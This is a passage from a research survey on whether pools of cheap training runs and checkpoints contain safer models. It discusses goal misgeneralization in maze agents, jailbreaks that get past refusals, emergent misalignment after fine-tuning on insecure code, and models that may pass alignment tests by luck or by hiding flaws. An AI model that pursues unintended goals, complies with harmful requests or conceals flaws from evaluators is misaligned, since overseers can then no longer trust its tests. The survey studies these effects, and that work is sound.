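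The standard recipe trains proxy models with 30 million weights, with about three runs for each kind of text, or 75 runs for 24 kinds. At $2 per GPU-hour and 25 percent utilization, all 75 runs would cost about $90, compared with about $1,350 for one model with 1 billion weights. Models this small use a GPU less efficiently, so the real cost of the 75 runs is higher, but the saving is still large.

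### Settings that reverse a ranking

A proxy can give the wrong ranking even for models of its own size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 125 million weights on two versions of a web collection, the original and one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave the better model at one typical learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate that is also typical.

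A single training step shows how this can happen. For a small learning rate η, the step lowers the loss on the test text by approximately

aη − bη²

where a measures how well the step's direction suits the test text, and b measures how much the curvature of the loss works against it. Suppose a is 1.0 and b is 4 for one dataset, and a is 0.9 and b is 2 for another. At a rate of 0.01, the first dataset lowers the loss more (0.0096 against 0.0088). At a rate of 0.1, the second does (0.07 against 0.06).

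Developers tune the learning rate for the final model to suit its data, so the best dataset is the one that does best after tuning. Wang and colleagues found that they could predict how datasets would rank after tuning by training the small proxy models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from proxies with 125 million weights correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with 1 billion weights. Proxies trained at the usual rate had produced many large disagreements with the tuned models' ranking. The team also proved that a low enough rate preserves the order of datasets in sufficiently wide random-feature models, a simplified kind of network.

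This method is designed to compare average losses. A model trained at a very low learning rate has barely moved from its starting weights, so it probably can't show how much the behavior of fully trained models would vary across seeds.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recommend tuning the small models much more thoroughly when testing changes to the model instead of the data. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but one was visible with 64 and accurate with 256.

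Small models need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million weights, 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, and at 134 million, 28.1 percent did. By the coverage formula, a 95 percent chance of finding such settings takes 37 random tries at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

Tuning can't fix every reversal, because sometimes the best choice itself changes with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) studied how often to repeat a small, valuable dataset during training. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 repetitions worked better than 8 for a model with 50 million weights, but 8 worked better at 80 million. At 520 million, 8 repetitions worked better with all twelve seeds tested, and the resulting models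 assigned the correct next token about 1.7 times as much probability, on average, as those trained with 16. The likely reason is that too much repetition harms larger models more.

To address this, they used the small runs to make a shortlist. At 35, 50 and 80 million weights, they measured how far each repetition count's loss was above the best, then extended the trend to the larger size and kept the three most promising counts. On both medical abstracts and court decisions, the shortlist included the best of the seven counts tested, at 200 million and at 520 million weights. Including the small runs, training only the shortlisted counts at 520 million weights would have taken about a third of the compute of training all seven. Reusing the best count from 80 million weights instead gave a much worse model.

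### When scores have two peaks

The results above concern averages or single runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied the whole distribution over seeds for emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and which seem to appear suddenly above a certain size. The evidence for such abilities usually comes from one run per size. Zhao and colleagues trained up to 250 small models at each size, changing only the seed.

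In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the scores formed two separate peaks, with some runs almost always right and others almost always wrong. The most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually as the models grew. A developer who trained one model per size could have seen either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the random seeds.

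An average over seeds hides these peaks. If a share p of runs succeeds with a score of H and the rest fail with a score of F, then

average = p × H + (1 − p) × F

The table compares three recipes for a developer who needs a score of at least 90.

| Recipe | Scores of individual runs | Average | Chance that one run is good enough | Chance that at least one of ten is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 70 | 70 | 0% | 0% |
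| B | 70% score 100, 30% score 0 | 70 | 70% | over 99.9% |
| C | 30% score 100, 70% score 0 | 30 | 30% | 97% |

Recipes A and B have the same average, but A never produces an acceptable model. Recipe C's average is less than half of A's, yet C is far better than A for a developer who can train ten models and recognize a good one. If increasing model size changed a recipe's results from C's pattern to B's, the average would rise from 30 to 70, although no run at either size would score near either average.

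Zhao and colleagues found a real case that resembles recipes A and B. They trained models to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The training questions fitted both rules. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent on new sentences that distinguished the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 seeds scored 100 percent and some scored 0. A developer who used the three-layer models to predict the six-layer results would have expected a score around 70 percent, which few of the six-layer models had.

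The same pattern appeared in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. Pretraining it 80 times would have taken too much compute, so the team replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights and continued training on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some runs scored near 0 because they never learned the answer format, while others scored 25 percent (chance) or more. The version with 1.5 billion weights learned the format with every seed. Learning an answer format is a rather shallow skill, and only part of each model started from random weights, but the result shows that the share of successful runs changed with size in a model that people use.

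The loss on the multiple-choice questions also had more than one peak, so the peaks aren't just a result of counting answers as right or wrong. The overall training loss had only one peak, and a developer who compared proxies by training loss would have missed the split.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar behavior in the PolyPythias runs. They gave each model a sequence of numbers followed by the start of the same sequence and checked whether it could continue the repetition. Some of the smaller models never learned to, while all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million weights. With only ten runs at each size, the true failure rate at either could still be as high as 26 percent.

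Increasing model size doesn't always raise the share of successful runs. In another of Zhao's tasks, counting from one number to another, widening the models first lowered that share and then raised it, while the successful runs improved throughout. A developer using proxies at two small widths could have wrongly expected the share to keep falling at larger widths.

It is also uncertain how much spread remains among large models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that only the larger models in their study grew more alike late in training, so small proxies may exaggerate the spread. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores varied greatly across seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even with the data order fixed.

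### Whether proxies can establish their own validity

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* by König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) sets out the main objection to proxy runs, which is that they establish an effect only at the small size. Proxies are good for controlled experiments because a researcher can change one thing at a time and repeat the run until the result is statistically clear. But applying the result to a larger model assumes that the effect still holds there, and researchers can test that assumption only by training larger models. The paper adds that researchers can't study an emergent behavior with models below the size at which it begins to appear.

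König and colleagues also discuss several replies, the most direct of which is to check the prediction on a large model. Predictions of the loss have held up well in such checks. In one case they cite, a developer accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

A check on one large model is much less informative about a spread. If proxies correctly predict that 60 percent of large runs will succeed, a single large run will still fail 40 percent of the time. A developer could instead train ten large models and accept the prediction if at least four succeed. This test would wrongly reject the prediction about 5 percent of the time if the true rate were 60 percent, and wrongly accept it about 12 percent of the time if the true rate were 20 percent. But training ten large models would already give the developer a pool to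 choose from.

Another reply is that researchers have already learned over many projects that scaling laws predict pretraining loss well, so a new project doesn't have to establish this again. Predictions of other outcomes have a weaker record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed published data and found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. Researchers have hardly any record yet of predicting the share of seeds that show a given behavior. Open projects that publish their training details could help build one.

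Theory can also support a proxy method, as Wang and colleagues' proof does for low learning rates. But the proof covers only the ranking of average losses in a simplified network, so it doesn't support predictions about seeds.

Zhao's results partly address the point about emergent behaviors. A few seeds may succeed at sizes where most still fail, so a developer who trains many small models may detect a behavior at a much smaller size than one who trains a single model at each size. This only works down to a certain size. In the counting task, no one-layer model succeeded on longer sequences, however wide it was. When every proxy fails, the developer can't tell whether the models are too small or the recipe is wrong.

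As a practical compromise, a developer could test the prediction in stages. They could estimate the share of successes at 50 and 150 million weights, use it to predict the share at 1 billion, and train 20 models of that size to check, which would cost about $27,000 by the estimate above. If the prediction failed, the developer would have no reason to trust it at 400 billion weights. If it succeeded, the prediction for the largest model would still be a guess, but the developer would have more reason to trust it.

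### Whether a small run can identify a good seed

There is no good reason to expect the best seed from a hundred small training runs to be a good choice for a large run. The seed determines the random numbers used to set the starting weights, and a larger model needs many more of these numbers and arranges them differently. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights one seed produces at different model sizes have no meaningful relation to each other.

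A good data order doesn't seem to carry over to a larger model either, even though both sizes can use the same order. In Yang and Park's experiment, it gave no advantage to models of the same size with new starting weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the training data had the largest influence on how often a model's refusals failed. Which prompts got through depended mainly on the individual pretraining run, and rerunning the same seed at the same size barely reproduced the pattern.

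Measuring the large run itself early in training is more promising. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the seed. All of them learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, but at different points in training. This ability relies on an internal component that attends to the previous token. The time at which the component formed predicted when the ability would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead time of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training.

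Howe's method predicted when a run would gain an ability that every normal run gained, which is easier than predicting whether it would. In a second language, where looking back at the previous token was useful apart from the ability, the component that does this also formed in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning the ability. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early sign in the model's behavior. To use this method, a developer would need to know which internal changes come before the desired behavior, which nobody knows for most chatbot behaviors.

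Small runs are therefore useful for estimating how often a recipe yields good models, provided the estimate holds at larger sizes. Suppose a developer trains 20 proxies with each of two recipes and estimates that one yields a good model 5 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With Pythia-410M as the proxy, the 40 runs would cost about $68,000. If the same rates held for Llama 3.1-405B, a 95 percent chance of at least one good model would take 59 pretraining runs with the first recipe, at about $5 billion, but only 5 with the second, at $425 million. The developer would still have to train and test all five, because the proxies can't be used to predict which of them would be good.

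## Whether cheap pools contain the differences that matter for alignment

The number of runs a developer needs depends on p, the share of runs that turn out well, which in turn depends on what the developer requires of a model. Alignment is a demanding standard because a model must pursue the goals its developers intended, not deceive people, and refuse to help with serious harm. A candidate that meets only some of these requirements may not be worth deploying, however much it differs from the other candidates.

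### Coverage and shared flaws

To define coverage exactly, let S be the set of models that meet all of a developer's requirements. The coverage of a pool of candidates f₁ to fₙ is

coverage = P(at least one of f₁, …, fₙ is in S)

Diversity measures compare the candidates with one another and do not depend on S. Two pools can therefore be equally diverse even if only one contains a safe model. Suppose two pools each have four chatbots, and a safe chatbot must refuse all four harmful requests in a test. The pools behave identically except on request 1.

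| Chatbot | Request 1 in pool 1 | Request 1 in pool 2 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refuses | complies | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| B | refuses | complies | refuses | complies | complies |
| C | refuses | complies | complies | refuses | complies |
| D | refuses | complies | complies | complies | refuses |

In both pools, any two chatbots disagree on half of the requests. But chatbot A in pool 1 is safe, while no chatbot in pool 2 is safe. A developer can't find a flaw that every candidate shares by counting disagreements, because the flaw doesn't make the candidates disagree.

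Such flaws usually come from something the candidates share, such as their training data, their reward signal or their pretrained parent. The five reward models that all favored short summaries with few numbers are an example. If z stands for everything the candidates share, and p(z) for the chance that a run with that z is good, then

coverage = average over z of [1 − (1 − p(z))ⁿ]

The earlier formula for fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model is the case where p(z) is r with probability q and zero otherwise. A developer who has settled on a parent, a dataset and a reward has only one z. If p(z) is zero for that z, training more seeds will not help, and the developer has to change something the candidates share.

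Having several requirements makes p smaller. If half of all runs meet each of five independent requirements, only 1 run in 32 meets all five, and 95 percent coverage takes 95 runs. If every run fails a sixth requirement, coverage is zero for a pool of any size.

You need a fairly large pool to tell a shared flaw from bad luck. If all n candidates have the flaw, the share of runs without it could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 percent confidence. This upper bound is 78 percent for two candidates, 45 percent for five and 5 percent for 59.

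### Agents that learn different goals

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Di Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes. When they replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents by simplifying the mazes, which cut one training run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in their seed, which set both their starting weights and the mazes they trained on.

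They began with 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, and tested each one on the same 1,000 new mazes. To separate goals from skill, they recorded which object an agent reached first and how long it took. A trained agent needs about 4 steps to reach an object, and an agent moving at random needs about 96. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 percent of the time, so they counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80 percent of mazes.

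Most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. But many of the same agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. The agents mostly kept their skill in both tests. A developer who had run only the red-line test would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

The likely explanation is that the agents receive images as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so in the green grid a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. An agent that finds its target in the green grid goes for the green line, while an agent that relies on the red grid goes for the gem. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56 percent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.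 Much of what looked like a preference for color or shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of grid, which the seed determined.

One of the 100 agents in the black-background version preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned the shape. It would have stood out if the designers had wanted an agent that seeks lines of any color. If 1 run in 100 produced such an agent, a 95 percent chance of getting at least one would take 299 runs, which is about 200 GPU-hours or $400.

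Some behaviors were rarer still. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single primary color. With 22 measurements per agent, some oddities were bound to appear, but these were extreme. If a developer wanted a behavior that occurs in 1 run in 512, it would take 1,533 runs to have a 95 percent chance of getting it at least once. If the behavior were dangerous, a pool of 59 runs would have an 11 percent chance of containing it, and a stress test that didn't check for it would miss it.

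These results come from small networks in one simple game, so the rates can't be extrapolated to chatbots. But the results show that the seed can change what a capable agent pursues.

### Compliance with harmful requests

In the best comparison of seeds on harmful requests, the scores differ somewhat but are all bad. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two ordinary instruction datasets, using versions without safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested each model after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

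The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 mentioned earlier was for Llama after four passes through the Dolly dataset. Some of that gap is luck. With 440 requests, test noise has a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the highest and lowest scores of five equally harmful models would differ by up to 4.6 points on average. This was also the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and length of training. Fine-tuning made all the models more harmful, and a developer who kept the least harmful of these five would still have a model that fulfilled nearly three quarters of the unsafe requests.

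Changing the data had a larger effect. Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the questions in each dataset produced much less harmful models than fine-tuning it on the original answers. After one pass over its answers to Dolly's questions, the model was safer than before fine-tuning.

The score also doesn't measure how harmful a response is. One of the fine-tuned Llama models technically fulfilled a hateful request with essentially harmless text, while a Mistral model answered the same request with highly toxic language. Two candidates with equal scores could differ in this way, and a developer would notice only by reading or grading the responses.

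Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that different pretraining runs fail on different jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), which supports the same conclusion. Such a pool can be very diverse without containing a safe model, because each candidate fails on some jailbreak, even if no single jailbreak works on all of them.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds

Researchers have compared both seeds and checkpoints for emergent misalignment. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment* (2025), two of the researchers who discovered the effect report that models fine-tuned identically except for the seed misbehave to different degrees, and advise training at least a couple of models for every setup. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on their insecure code cost about $32 per run, so 59 runs would cost about $1,900.

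Telling the good runs from the bad ones is harder. Even GPT-4o, which showed the strongest effect, gave misaligned answers only about 20 percent of the time, on eight questions the team had selected. Small changes in wording could change the rate a lot. One reader of the post fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B and got an answer that proposed a worldwide surveillance state. The reader then collected 1,000 more answers to the same question, and none was as misaligned. A developer who ran only a short test would probably have called that model safe.

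Schreiber and Goldstein used a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code.

Some of the earlier cases in which only one of two seeds led to misalignment depend on the cutoff for statistical significance. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points worse than its copy and counted as unaffected, while a run of Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points worse and counted as misaligned, because the DeepSeek result was noisier.

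The two models that were misaligned with both seeds each have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. Fewer seeds of a frontier model might therefore be unaffected, but two seeds per model are too few to tell.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints throughout each fine-tuning run of about 40 steps. For every affected run, they looked for the last checkpoint that was not significantly worse than its secure-code copy, and measured what share of the coding skill the model had learned by then. They did the same with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The table shows this share for the four largest models that became misaligned.

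| Model | Seed | Alignment test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 93% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | no problem found | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 98.5% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 97% | no problem found |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 75% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | no problem found | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 87% | 93% |

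In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, an earlier checkpoint passed the alignment test and had at least 90 percent of the skill. Choosing an earlier fine-tuning checkpoint helped much more here than it did for ordinary accuracy, where it gained almost nothing. The useful checkpoints often came from the first half of the run, so finding one doesn't depend on late checkpoints being very different from one another.

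A checkpoint could pass one test and fail the other. With seed 200, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base passed the alignment test until step 36 but began to fail TruthfulQA after step 3, when it had learned almost nothing. For both models where one seed produced no useful checkpoint, the other seed produced one that passed both tests with at least 87 percent of the skill. A small pool that combines seeds and checkpoints can therefore have better coverage than either source alone, for little extra compute.

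Passing is a weak guarantee, though. A checkpoint passes if the test detects no difference, and searching backward from the end of the run for the first pass favors checkpoints that passed by chance. The researchers also tried adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring out bad behavior. On these, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code copy. The early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained model, so the ordinary test had evidently missed misalignment that was already there.

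Early stopping also failed when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after learning 39 percent of the task, and no checkpoint avoided misalignment while keeping 90 percent of the task learning. Bad medical advice overlaps with what the alignment test measures, so a model can hardly learn to give it without becoming misaligned. Insecure code is only distantly related to the test, which leaves time to stop training after a model learns the task but before it becomes misaligned.

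This distinction may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no good alternative when they varied the learning-rate schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice. They required a lower training loss as well as better alignment, which excluded models that had only learned less. With 24 harmfulness questions, the largest alignment advantage among models with lower loss was 15.7 points on a 100-point scale. It shrank to 4.9 points with 100 questions and 2.1 with 320, so nearly all of it was noise. The schedules may also have been too similar to produce different solutions, because cyclic schedules with the same learning rate gave almost identical loss curves. The experiment covered one model and one dataset.

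Lowering the learning rate can reduce misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3 percent of the default rate, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave them no access to checkpoints. This reduced misalignment by 76 percent and kept 98 percent of the coding performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a developer who tried several might do better.

### Changing the data instead of the seed

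If a flaw comes from data that all the candidates share, a pool with varied data should have better coverage than a pool with varied seeds. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One version of the data had most of that text removed. Others had extra synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes situations and behaved either well or badly.

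The models answered 4,174 questions written to test them. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each pretrained model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
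| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

It would be hard to get a drop from 45 to 9 percent by choosing among seeds. If scores averaged 45 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the best of 59 runs would score about 33 percent on average. That standard deviation is an assumption, because Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat any run with a new seed. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since scores also fell on situations the documents did not cover, and fell again when the team added the documents at other stages of training.

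The effect also persisted after post-training, in which all the models went through the same fine-tuning on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, against 9 percent for the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI. But post-training partly changed the models' ranking. The model whose training data included documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text, so a developer should compare such candidates after post-training.

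For a cheap pool, the most useful finding is that the documents can be added late. After post-training, models that saw them throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for models that saw them only in a final stage of a billion tokens. By the earlier cost formula, that stage costs about $90 for a model of this size, and fine-tuning on example answers adds about $370. A developer could therefore make 59 candidates with different late data for about $27,000, which is less than one new pretraining run costs, although training on answer pairs would add to this.

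Adding the documents lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points. The test, a choice between two written options, is also much simpler than real use. It shows what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, but a capable model might act differently over a long task with tools. Varying this part of the data does not remove every shared flaw. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment in later fine-tuning.

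### What laboratories disclose

Laboratories already test several versions of a model before release, but mainly to estimate its risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on snapshots from different points in training and on the final release candidate. The snapshots included some that had been through broad safety training and some "helpful-only" versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

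Some snapshots did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on tests of hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic based its assessment of dangerous capabilities on the highest score that any snapshot reached, which is a cautious way to estimate what a model might be able to do. The differences in scores suggest that checkpoints of a frontier model can differ in ways that matter for safety, although test noise and the removal of safety training in some versions could explain part of the variation.

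Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, also mentions snapshots and a helpful-only version, and outside testers received different versions of the model. Most of the published results are for the final snapshot. Fable and Mythos count as one candidate because they have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Their successors also share weights and differ only in safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November.

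Neither system card's description of Anthropic's model testing mentions comparing independent pretraining runs or post-training runs with different seeds. Anthropic may make such comparisons without publishing them. Tulu 3's developers reported keeping the best of three fine-tuning seeds for their largest model, but they compared average benchmark scores, which could favor a more capable model over a safer one. Choosing by alignment tests instead would weaken those tests as evidence of safety, because the chosen model may have scored well through luck or by hiding its flaws.
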